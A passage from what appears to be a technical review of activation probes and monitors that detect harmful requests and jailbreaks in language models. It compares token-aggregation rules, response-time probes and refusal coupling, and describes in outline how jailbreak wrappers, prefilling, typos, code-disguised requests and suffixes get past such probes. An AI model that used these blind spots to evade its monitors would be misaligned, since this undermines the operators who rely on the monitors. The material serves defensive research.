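A probe that keeps only 64 numbers might discard the signal, so Doda also trained wider ones. With 1,024 numbers, the hit rate on wrapped requests rose to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral (87.6%) and fell to 55.7% for OLMo3, so the extra width did not reliably help.

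### What the probe captures of a missed jailbreak

The 64 numbers are weighted sums of the state's components, so together they cover a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. A change in the state at right angles to that subspace leaves the score as it was. For any direction d, Doda calculated the share of its squared length, or energy, that lies inside the subspace:

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

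Here Πd is the part of d inside the subspace. If a state had two numbers and the probe read only the first, the direction (3, 4) would have an E of 9/25, or 36%.

In the three models, the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average harmful one had an E of 9.0% to 12.6%. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed jailbreak had an E of only 2.4% to 3.5%. A random direction would have an E of about 1.6%, since the subspace has 64 of the 4,096 dimensions. The probe therefore captures little of what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

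This result follows partly from the definitions. The missed jailbreaks are the ones the probe scored as harmless, so they must differ from harmless prompts mainly in ways the probe ignores. Doda suggests that the probe relies on a shortcut and catches a jailbreak only when its final state still resembles that of a plainly worded harmful request. This is plausible given the training data, and it would also explain why the wider probes failed, since they learned from the same plain prompts.

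### The same probe on the request's own tokens

Doda then applied the unchanged probes to every token of the jailbreaks they had missed. Doda searched each wrapper for the exact token sequence of the harmful request and found it in 87 of the 250 missed jailbreaks for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo3. In all 279 cases, the probe fired on the request but had not fired on the final token. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the end of the prompt.

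Scoring every token rather than just one, and taking the maximum, flagged 100% of the jailbreaks in all three models. But it also flagged 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so it couldn't tell the two apart.

That failure also weakens the finding about the 279 requests. For Llama, the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as in the harmful requests. The probe learned only from final tokens, so its scores elsewhere may mean something different. A high score somewhere in a harmful request is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected harm there. Doda still showed that the signal the probe responds to can be strong in the middle of a prompt and absent at the end. In a sample of plain harmful requests, however, the score usually stayed high through the final token.

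### Scoring the whole sequence

Doda's alternative to the maximum considers how the states change over the user's text. It first reduces each token's state to 64 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as moving among a few unobserved conditions, here two, each of which tends to produce its own range of vectors. The score compares how probable the two models make the sequence z₁, …, z_T:

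s = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

Dividing the difference in log probability by the number of tokens, T, keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. If a 50-token prompt has a log probability of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,100 under the harmless one, its score is 100/50 = 2, so the harmful model fits it better. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

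| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrapped requests caught | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Final-token misses recovered | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught more jailbreaks than the final-token probe and raised fewer false alarms. But every wrapped prompt in the study was harmful, and the XSTest prompts are short and unwrapped, so a detector that only responded to long, unusual prompts would also have done well. Length probably plays some part, since longer XSTest prompts tended to score as more harmful, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Doda offers the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector, and lists jailbreaks of controlled length as future work.

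### Rules for combining token scores

Most probes that read many tokens combine them with simpler rules, called aggregation. In the table, h_t is the state at token t, s_t = w · h_t + b is the linear probe's score there, and T is the number of tokens.

| Rule | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_T |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T |
| Maximum | max over t of s_t |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | max over t of e_t, where e_t = α s_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1} and e₀ = 0 |
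| Maximum of rolling means | max over t of (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−W+1}) / W |
| Attention weighting | Σ_t a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j) |
| MultiMax | Σ_k max over t of (v_k · y_t), where y_t = MLP(h_t) |

An EMA is a running score that gives the newest token a fixed weight, α, while the influence of older tokens fades. A rolling mean averages the scores in a window of W neighbouring tokens. Attention weighting uses two learned vectors, q to set how much each token counts and v to set the score it contributes. In MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, a small network first transforms each state. Several "heads" then score the tokens, each with its own vector v_k, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head.

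The following invented scores show how the simpler rules differ. The first prompt has a harmful request of three tokens in the middle of harmless text:

−2, −2, −1, 3, 4, 3, −1, −2, −2, −2

The second is harmless throughout but contains one alarming word:

−2, −2, −2, −2, 5, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2

With α = 0.5 and windows of three tokens, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Harmful request | One alarming word |
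|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 |
| EMA | 2.72 | 1.56 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.33 | 0.33 |

The last token's score doesn't distinguish the two prompts, and the maximum ranks them in the wrong order. The mean ranks them correctly, but only while the prompts are short. If the harmful request came with another 990 tokens that each scored −2, dilution would lower its mean to −1.98, below that of the short harmless prompt. The EMA and the rolling mean work best here because the harmful scores are next to each other, while the alarming word stands alone. The rolling mean separates the prompts more because a single high score moves the EMA a lot when α is 0.5.

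Another advantage of the rules based on a maximum is that text an attacker adds after a request can't lower the highest score among the request's own tokens, because it can't change the states there. An adversarial suffix that suppresses refusal at the end of the prompt therefore leaves the maximum, the EMA's peak, the best rolling mean and MultiMax at least as high as before, though it can lower the mean or draw attention weight away from the request. But text placed before the request can change every state that follows.

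The same property makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 1% chance of setting off a probe that takes the maximum. With 900,000 tokens, a false alarm is almost certain.

### Averages on short texts, peaks on long ones

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B: last token, mean, maximum, maximum of rolling means, attention weighting, and a "softmax" rule that weights each token by its own score. Their probes detect high-stakes conversations, those that could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical advice can count, so the target is broader than misuse. They trained the probes on synthetic texts, mostly no longer than a couple of hundred words, and tested them on other datasets.

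Attention weighting, softmax and the mean did best, with similar results. The last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the rolling means came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words revealed the stakes of those conversations. The researchers think the rules ranked this way overall because the stakes of a conversation often depend on context from all of its tokens.

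Even their preferred attention probe produced both false positives and false negatives in the invented example. The word "emergency" made it flag a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and removing the word removed the flag. It also scored a harmful request lower when it came after a request for a holiday itinerary. In a prompt about a signal jammer, "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more attention weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

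Different rules work better on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests. The probes read only the user's input, at a layer halfway up the model. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to the maximum length, in which a request came before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

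The table includes a "rolling attention" probe, which applies attention weighting within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest-scoring window. The last column covers harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
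| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The mean fails, as expected, because it dilutes the request among the other tokens. Attention weighting should be able to concentrate on the request, but its weights must sum to one over the whole prompt, so a long prompt can still dilute it. If q · h_t is higher by 5 on each of a request's 20 tokens than on the rest, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request then gets 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 0.3% in one of 900,000. Rolling attention limits this dilution by normalizing the weights over ten tokens at a time.

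Some of the misses may come from the thresholds, which the researchers set on short prompts. The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the harmful ones it missed. The linear probes were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had tuned the training setup for larger probes. On other datasets, their linear probe did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression.

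Training on long prompts fixed most of the attention probe's problem but took 22 times the resources. The researchers therefore selected the rolling attention probe for further work, but noted that several designs performed too similarly to rank. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at ones resembling MultiMax.

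On 12 general classification tasks with similar training and test data, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any alternative. Together with McKenzie and colleagues' results, this suggests that averaging works well when the evidence fills much of the text, and that peaks matter when the evidence may be a short request in a very long text.

### Requiring sustained evidence

Anthropic's probe design combines smoothing over neighbouring tokens with a reading of the entire depth of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that detects requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, ψ_t, and learns a weight for every component. It keeps scoring as the model writes its reply. During training, the researchers average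 the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (1/16) Σ (w · ψ_{t−k} + b), for k = 0 to 15

When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because the system then needs to store only one number between tokens. Averaging gives a single unusual token less influence than a run of suspicious ones.

The training labels apply to whole conversations, which is a problem for a probe that scores every token. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless text, and only one may turn harmful later. A standard training objective would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The probe's training loss instead weights each token's error by exp(z̄_t), divided by the sum of these values over the conversation. Low-scoring tokens then add little to the loss, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a large penalty.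 A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation still incurs a large penalty, which is appropriate when one flag is enough to stop a reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to jailbreak the system. Each classifier's threshold allowed it to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes that read fewer layers did consistently worse. Smoothing over windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and more attacks succeeded with no smoothing or heavy smoothing. The probe nearly matched a classifier built from a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

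The production version reads Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial, it passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. The final score for an escalated conversation weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this kind of probe still depends too much on a few high-scoring tokens. Experts discussing biology or chemistry use many of the same terms as people with harmful aims, so isolated terms can cause false alarms. Their probe starts from the same 16-token averages and trains on the mean of the eight highest ones:

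z = (1/8) Σ z̄_t, over the eight windows with the highest z̄_t

A second term in the training objective penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations. It measures the variance of z̄_t, giving more weight to windows with higher scores. The term excludes harmful conversations because evidence of harm may legitimately appear in separate places.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in hit rate over strong probes that also score token by token. An ablation, which adds the parts one at a time, shows smaller gains on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. For Llama-3.1-8B on chemistry prompts, Anthropic's design scored 78.9%, averaging the top eight windows raised this to 81.0%, and adding the variance term raised it to 81.7%. The standard deviations across runs were between 1 and 3 points, so the last gain may be noise.

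The eight windows the formula selects are also not necessarily independent evidence, because windows can overlap. Each token belongs to as many as 16 windows, so one extreme token could raise all eight. Averaging within each window provides most of the protection against single-token spikes, and using eight windows may mainly affect what the probe learns in training.

The new probe's advantage was largest on long technical conversations of around 3,000 tokens. It did slightly worse than the strongest alternative on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets, where texts averaged about 300 tokens. It still raised false alarms on long, harmless expert discussions.

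He and colleagues also varied which activations the probe read. Outputs from the attention or MLP steps worked better than the residual stream. On chemistry prompts, MLP outputs improved the same AUROC measure by 6.6 to 12 points. A poor result from a residual-stream probe may therefore reflect the choice of activations as well as tokens.

### Typos near the reading position

A single-token probe is also vulnerable to ordinary typing mistakes. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained probes to separate malicious from benign prompts, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. Its basic probe reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the token that ends the user's turn. About three small changes near the end of each test prompt, such as a neighbouring-key typo or a full stop in place of a question mark, lowered the hit rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of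 1%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

A typo rotates the state at its own token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees in the three models studied. The effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads a single token just after a typo therefore gets most of the disturbance, while one that reads many tokens can rely on tokens the typo affected less.

The researchers compared five probes on these clustered typos and on a harsher test with a typo in every second word. The table gives the percentage-point change in hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

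| Probe | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-turn token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Reading more tokens almost eliminated the problem when the typos were close together. When they were spread throughout the prompt, a plain average over all the tokens did worst, because it couldn't give the damaged ones less weight. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP at the same single token didn't help. The MLP's hit rate fell by 12.5 points on the clustered typos, so token position mattered more than the classifier's complexity.

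David and colleagues also tried another way to use a single-token probe. They add about 30 fixed tokens after the user's message, read the state at the last one, and discard the added tokens before the model replies. This puts the reading position far enough from the typos for their effect to fade. The hit rate was then 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with clustered typos. Training the original probe on examples with typos recovered less, reaching 93.8%.

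Typos were still a smaller problem than unfamiliar data. When the researchers left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the five probes' accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%, even without typos. Adding the fixed tokens raised the single-token probe's accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%.

### Does reading more tokens reduce coupling?

A probe that is robust to wrappers, long prompts and typos may still miss the harmful requests that the model answers. These studies measure robustness, but hardly any compare a probe's misses with the model's refusals. Mishra and colleagues measured the coupling between the two, but only for probes that read a single position.

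Cunningham and colleagues come closest to addressing the operator's concern, because they count an attack as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer and the classifier fails to flag it. They also found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. This suggests the probe and the external classifier make partly different errors. But the researchers didn't compare the probe's hit rates on refused and answered requests, so their results don't show whether the probe's errors differ from Claude's failures to refuse.

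The typo study hints that refusal and probes can weaken together. With a typo in every second word, Llama answered 20% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, Gemma 16% and Qwen3 8%. Typos of this kind also lowered the hit rate of every probe in the comparison. But each percentage comes from only about 50 prompts, and the researchers didn't check whether the probes missed the same prompts that the models began to answer.

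Karne's results on indirectly worded requests allow a more direct comparison. The attention probe, which reads all the tokens, caught barely more of the requests the model answered than the linear probe at the last instruction token did. The ratio of the hit rate on refused requests to the hit rate on answered ones was the same for both probes. In this test, reading the whole prompt made almost no difference to how much the probe depended on refusal.

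The type of disguise may explain why aggregation helped Doda's probes so much more. A jailbreak template usually leaves the harmful request in the prompt, so some tokens express it openly, while an indirect request may have no such tokens. Kramár and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their rolling attention probe missed only 2.4% of attacks made with existing jailbreak methods, many of which add text around a request or alter its form. The probe missed 42.5% when a language model rewrote the requests as part of a story.

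Which tokens the rule includes could matter as much as how it combines them. Doda's sequence model covers only the user's text and leaves out the template tokens, where coupling to refusal is strongest. A probe with learned attention weights over the full prompt could put most of its weight on those tokens if they predict the training labels best. The probe would then depend on the refusal decision much as a probe at the last template token does.

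## Reading while the model writes its response

A probe can also read the model's response, either scoring every token as the model writes, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does, or reading only the first few tokens. The states at these tokens can reflect what the model has written. Prompt states can't, but causal attention gives them a different advantage.

### What the response cannot change

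The response cannot alter the states at the prompt tokens, because those tokens come earlier. This matters most for prefilling, an attack on services that let users write the start of the model's reply. The attacker writes an opening that sounds willing, and the model tends to continue in the same way. A probe at the last instruction token gives the same score with or without that opening. The score would also stay the same if the model sampled an unlucky first word, or if someone interfered with the model's states only while it was writing. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that refusal collapsed under prefilling while the reading of harm from the prompt tokens stayed intact.

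By this argument the score stays the same, which doesn't help if the probe had already missed the request. The argument also doesn't apply to attacks that change the prompt, which include most of the jailbreaks discussed so far. The operator also has to define the reading position carefully. If a probe reads whatever token comes just before the model starts generating, then under prefilling it reads a token from the attacker's opening. A probe tied to the end of the user's turn, or to the last template token, avoids this.

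By the time the model writes its reply, it has done more computation than it had at the end of the prompt. A probe at the end of the prompt may classify a request hidden inside a programming exercise as harmless, even though the answer then states plainly what the user wanted. This can happen even if the model always picks its most probable next token, in which case the prompt fully determines the reply and the reply contains no information that the prompt lacked.

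### Harm and refusal directions in the reply

*HARC* extends the harm and refusal directions from the prompt to the reply. At each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the first 32 response tokens. They did this for ordinary answers to harmless requests, for refusals of harmful requests, and for harmful answers. The models normally refuse, so the researchers obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction while the model was writing. If B, R and H are the average states for harmless answers, refusals and harmful answers, the two directions are

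harm direction = H − B

refusal direction = R − H

each scaled to length 1. The model complies in both H and B, so compliance should cancel out of the harm direction. The requests behind R and H are both harmful, so the harm of the request should cancel out of the refusal direction. The paper's prompt-side directions lack this control, because nearly every harmful prompt in their training set is also one that the model refuses.

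In five model families, the two response directions were distinct, and each was broadly aligned with the corresponding prompt direction. The alignment was weak in Qwen2.5-7B, with cosine similarities of about 0.3 at layer 27. A probe fitted to prompts may therefore need refitting to work on responses.

### Three jailbreak families

The researchers then measured successful jailbreaks along all four directions. They used one attack method from each of three families: a persona for the model to play, a reworded request, and a request hidden in computer code. These are the results at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B:

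| Jailbreak family | Harm, in the prompt | Refusal, in the prompt | Harm, in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewording | suppressed | present | strong |
| Hidden in code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

The harm reading comes from the last instruction token, and the refusal reading comes from a template token after it. Of the three families, a probe along the harm direction would catch only the persona attacks, and one along the refusal direction would catch only the rewordings. Using both would still miss the requests hidden in code, because their prompt readings look like those of harmless requests.

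The harm scores rose again once the model was writing its response. Replies to the persona and rewording attacks scored about as high as other harmful replies. Replies to the code attacks scored lower but could still be told apart from harmless ones. The model's states can therefore indicate harm in its own output even when they did not indicate it in the request.

In the rewording result, the model complied even though the prompt-side refusal reading was high. A probe at that position would have caught requests the model failed to refuse, which is not usually expected of a probe that reads refusal. One possible reason is that the refusal direction is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at a template token, so it may capture more than the decision to refuse.

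Each family is represented by a single attack method, and the results are less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B. In one of the paper's analyses, the reworded requests have moderate to high readings on both prompt directions, but in another, rewording drives the harm reading below zero in both models. Only the code attacks clearly read as harmless at the end of the prompt in both models.

The response readings may also make a probe look better than it would perform in practice. For each type of input, the researchers plotted the reading at the response token where it peaked, because different attacks express harm at different points. An operator doesn't know in advance which attack is being used, so a working probe would need a rule for combining readings across tokens, and its false alarm rate would depend on that rule.

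### Training that ties harm to refusal

The paper's remedy is to train the model so that both directions become active on harmful inputs. For a harmful prompt, the training loss includes

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm is the cosine similarity between the state at the last instruction token and the harm direction, p_ref is the same for the template token and the refusal direction, and m is 0.5. A prompt with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, most of it from the weak refusal reading. For harmless prompts, the loss instead penalises any positive reading. The researchers apply the same terms to the average over the first 32 response tokens, and add one term that rewards explicit refusals and another that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless inputs close to the original.

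The two readings become linked because training pushes both up on harmful inputs and down on harmless ones, although nothing in this loss compares them with each other.

This training reduced jailbreak success much more for some attacks than for others. Success was measured by a judge's average rating of the replies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.47 to 0.06 for rewording and from 0.66 to 0.01 for persuasion, but only from 0.35 to 0.29 for requests hidden in code. Refusals of alarming but harmless prompts also fell, from 11% to 3.5%.

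After training, the code attacks still looked harmless at both the prompt and the response. According to the paper, the training signal on them is weak because their states are almost at right angles to both directions. But the cosine between a state and a fixed direction changes fastest when the two are at right angles, which suggests the signal should not be weak there. A simpler explanation is that the training set contained no requests disguised in this way, so the model never learned to treat them as harmful.

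Such training will probably make a harm probe less independent of refusal. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, and a probe catches 25 of the 40 that the model answers. Together they stop 85. Now suppose that training makes the model also refuse whenever the probe's harm reading is high. The model alone then stops 85, so the system is no less safe than before, but the probe catches none of the remaining 15 because their harm readings are low.

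The effect could be milder, because the training also moved persona and rewording attacks towards the harmful region, which might make a probe more accurate overall. But the stated aim is to make any attack that suppresses one direction suppress the other, so a wording that defeats the model would tend to defeat the probe too. The researchers didn't test attacks designed with the training in mind, but they found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

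A researcher could measure the change by fitting the same kind of probe before and after the training and comparing its hit rate on the harmful requests that the model still answers. If that rate falls while AUROC rises, the probe has become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones overall, but worse at catching those the model fails to refuse.

### A response-time probe whose results no longer stand

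*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a linear probe for replies that a user has prefilled. The probe averages the model's states over the first five tokens the model itself writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system halts the reply and returns a refusal. In the paper's tests, none of 40 prefilling attacks succeeded on any of seven models with the probe in place, and the probe raised no false alarms on 50 harmless prompts. But the probe halted only 78% to 82% of the attacks, and the rest failed without its intervention.

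In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including those for the response-time probe. The design is still a reasonable proposal, but these experiments give no evidence that it works.

The paper also claimed that the probe uses a different subspace from refusal steering, because the probe's weights and the steering vector had cosine similarities below 0.04 in six of the seven models. The correction also covers this result. Even accurate figures would have been weak evidence, since random directions give similar values. Several of the probes also read layer 1, while the steering acted at layer 14, and the same property can have quite different directions in different layers.

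Mitra's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on the experiments, is that any defence that intervenes only when a state looks unlike harmless ones will miss an attack that makes the state look harmless. Checking again at every token doesn't help as long as the state still looks harmless. This is close to true by definition, and it also applies to probes that read the model while it writes its response. An attacker will get past such a probe if they can get the model to write harmful content while its state stays on the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

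### Asking the model how a disclaimer would fit

Models that comply with a harmful request sometimes add a warning at the end. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, take this as a sign that the model can recognise harm in its own reply. Their method, SafeProbing, uses the model's word predictions instead of a classifier on its activations. At chosen points in the reply, the system appends the phrase "Note that this is" and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

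loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | conversation so far, "Note that this is", earlier tokens of the phrase)

The sum runs over the n tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low loss means the model assigns a high probability to the phrase coming next. The threshold is 2.0, or a typical probability of about 14% per token. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, under one family of jailbreaks, the lowest loss in each reply averaged 0.58, or about 56% per token.

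The system checks a random 20% of the steps and stops the reply if the loss ever falls below the threshold. The appended words never reach the user. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model runs the checks while the original writes the reply, so the fine-tuning can't affect the quality of the answers.

Across seven families of jailbreak, the share of attacks that ended in a safe output rose from 31.0% to 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% for Mistral-7B. Because the check can only stop replies, it must have caught about 93% of the harmful requests that Qwen would otherwise have answered ((95.1 − 31.0) / (100 − 31.0)), and about 98% for Mistral. The probes in Karne's study, which read only the prompt, caught about a fifth of such requests.

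That comparison is rough, because the attacks and the thresholds differ. SafeProbing also had an easier target, because the harm was already apparent from the text. It counted an attack as successful when Llama Guard 3 classified the reply as harmful. A reply whose danger takes expertise to recognise might escape both Llama Guard 3 and SafeProbing. However, SafeProbing produced few false positives, flagging 18 of the alarming but harmless XSTest prompts for Qwen and 11 for Mistral.

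Timing mattered a great deal for Qwen. The table shows the share of attacks with a safe outcome:

| When the system checks | Automated strategy search | Nested tasks | Disguise and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 26.7% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Once, after the full reply | 28.8% | 33.1% | 61.5% |
| At 5% of steps | 93.1% | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| At 20% of steps | 96.0% | 87.9% | 95.6% |

The researchers conclude that the signal is strongest just after the model writes something harmful and fades later. Part of the gain may instead come from repeated checking, because a system that checks many times and stops at the lowest loss has many more chances to cross a fixed threshold. A fair test would give the single final check a looser threshold, so that both versions raised the same number of false alarms. For Mistral, the final check alone already did well, with 75.6% to 91.0% safe outcomes.

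### Response positions with nothing in them yet

Diffusion language models start with a block of masked positions where the reply will go and fill them in over many steps, several at a time, rather than from left to right. Attention runs in both directions, so the states at these positions depend on the prompt even before the model fills any of them in.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained two linear classifiers on such models with the same 2,048 labelled requests. One reads the average final-layer state over the prompt, and the other reads the average over the masked response positions. Their detector combines the two scores:

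s = λ · p_prompt + (1 − λ) · p_response

It rejects a request before decoding if s reaches a threshold. The researchers chose both λ and the threshold on held-out data without jailbreaks. These are the results for LLaDA-8B, with attack success in the first four rows:

| | No detector | Prompt only | Response only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with masked gaps to fill | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
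| Repeated rewording | 100.0% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Nested tasks | 100.0% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| Average over nine sets of harmful prompts | 63.3% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 15.6% |

The readings at the two positions have almost the same average, but they fail on different attacks, so combining them stops most of those that still succeeded. On another model, Dream-7B, however, nested tasks still succeeded 87.2% of the time against the combined detector.

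The study also illustrates why causal attention matters. Computing the prompt reading in the same pass as the masked response positions raised average attack success against that classifier from 11.3% to 17.6%. In a diffusion model, the response positions can affect the prompt states, so the prompt reading is not guaranteed to be free of interference from the response.

The advantage may not carry over to ordinary chat models. Much of it comes from an attack that places masked gaps in the prompt, which is specific to diffusion models. The classifier also reads the model while the response positions are still empty, so it reads how the model prepares to answer, whereas a probe on a normal reply can read the answer itself.

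### Whether the probe reads the refusal itself

A refusal is easy to recognise from its first few words. If a researcher labels conversations by whether the request was harmful, and the model refused most of the harmful ones, then a response probe can score well by detecting refusals. Such a probe would flag harmful requests that the model had already refused, where no backup was needed, and miss those it complied with.

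Hazimeh and colleagues checked for this by grouping the response classifier's scores by the type of request and by what the model eventually did:

| Request | Model's response | Number | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | answered | 698 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmless | refused | 22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Harmful | refused | 710 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
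| Harmful | answered | 1,575 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median score is low in the second row and high in the fourth, the opposite of what we would expect if the classifier detected only the coming refusal. But some harmless requests that the model refused scored high, and the researchers accept that refusal probably contributes in some cases. There were only 22 refused harmless requests, so the top tenth is two or three prompts.

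The classifier gave nine in ten of the refused harmful requests a score of at least 0.94, but it gave a tenth of the answered ones 0.06 or less. Its misses are therefore concentrated on the requests that the model answers, so it is not statistically independent of refusal. Some attacks may be harder for both the classifier and the model to recognise, which would also produce this pattern.

The response directions in *HARC* give another reason for concern. By definition, the gap between the average refusal and the average harmful answer, measured along the harm direction, is

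(R − H) · harm direction = ‖R − H‖ × cos(refusal direction, harm direction)

At layer 27 this cosine is 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B. Both are positive, so the average refusal lies further along the harm direction than the average harmful answer. A probe that used this direction would still score harmful answers above harmless ones, but it would give its highest scores to refusals. A threshold tuned on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers could easily be too high to catch the harmful answers.

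One way to test whether a probe is independent of refusal is to collect many more of the rare combinations of request and response, especially harmless requests that the model refused, and report results for each group separately. Another is to attach the same stock refusal to harmless and harmful requests and see whether the score depends on the request or the refusal. Training can also help if every harmful example contains a harmful answer and refusals are labelled as safe, because nothing in the training set then teaches the probe to treat refusal as a sign of harm.

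If the probe flags a reply that is already a refusal, the user sees little difference, since the system replaces one refusal with another. The flag does matter if it also triggers a resource-intensive second check or counts against the user's account.

### How much the model writes before the probe fires

Unlike a prompt-side probe, a response-side probe can't act until the model has written part of its reply. The averages in *HARC* cover 32 tokens, so a probe built the same way couldn't give its first score until the model had written that many.

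Harmful text usually appears some way into a reply. *Kelp* (2025) used a language model to find the first harmful word in each reply of a test collection, and only 1.25% of the samples had one among the first ten words. A system that holds back a short stretch of text could therefore often stop a reply before the user sees anything dangerous. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that reads 18% of the tokens on average and judges replies almost as well as one that reads the full text. That would be 90 tokens of a 500-token reply, which may be too late to keep harmful text from the user.

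The extra computation is a smaller problem. On 63 harmful prompts, *AERIC* (2026) measured a 2.34% increase in average response time for a monitor that reads the states the model computes anyway. SafeProbing needs more computation, because each check requires predictions for words that the model isn't going to write.

A researcher could measure how much harmful text gets out by marking the first harmful token in each reply and counting the tokens between it and the point where the probe fires. An average share of tokens doesn't measure this. Repeating the count while holding back different amounts of text would show how much delay an operator has to accept to keep the harmful text that gets out to a given level.

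### Whether the opening tokens carry the decision

Reading only the first few tokens limits the exposure, but if harmful words rarely appear among the first ten, a probe there has hardly any harmful content to read. Its score must then come mostly from what the model has retained of the prompt, or from the decision to comply or refuse, which the first word often reveals.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on states from immediately after the first reply token to predict whether the finished reply would be harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies to prompts from five benchmarks, its accuracy ranged from 65% to 88%. Some of the results for Qwen3-8B rest on very few harmful replies. On one benchmark, the published scores are consistent with a test set of 94 replies in which the detector caught the only harmful reply and raised one false alarm. When the researchers trained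 the detector on one benchmark and tested it on the others, its average F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, fell to between 42 and 72 out of 100.

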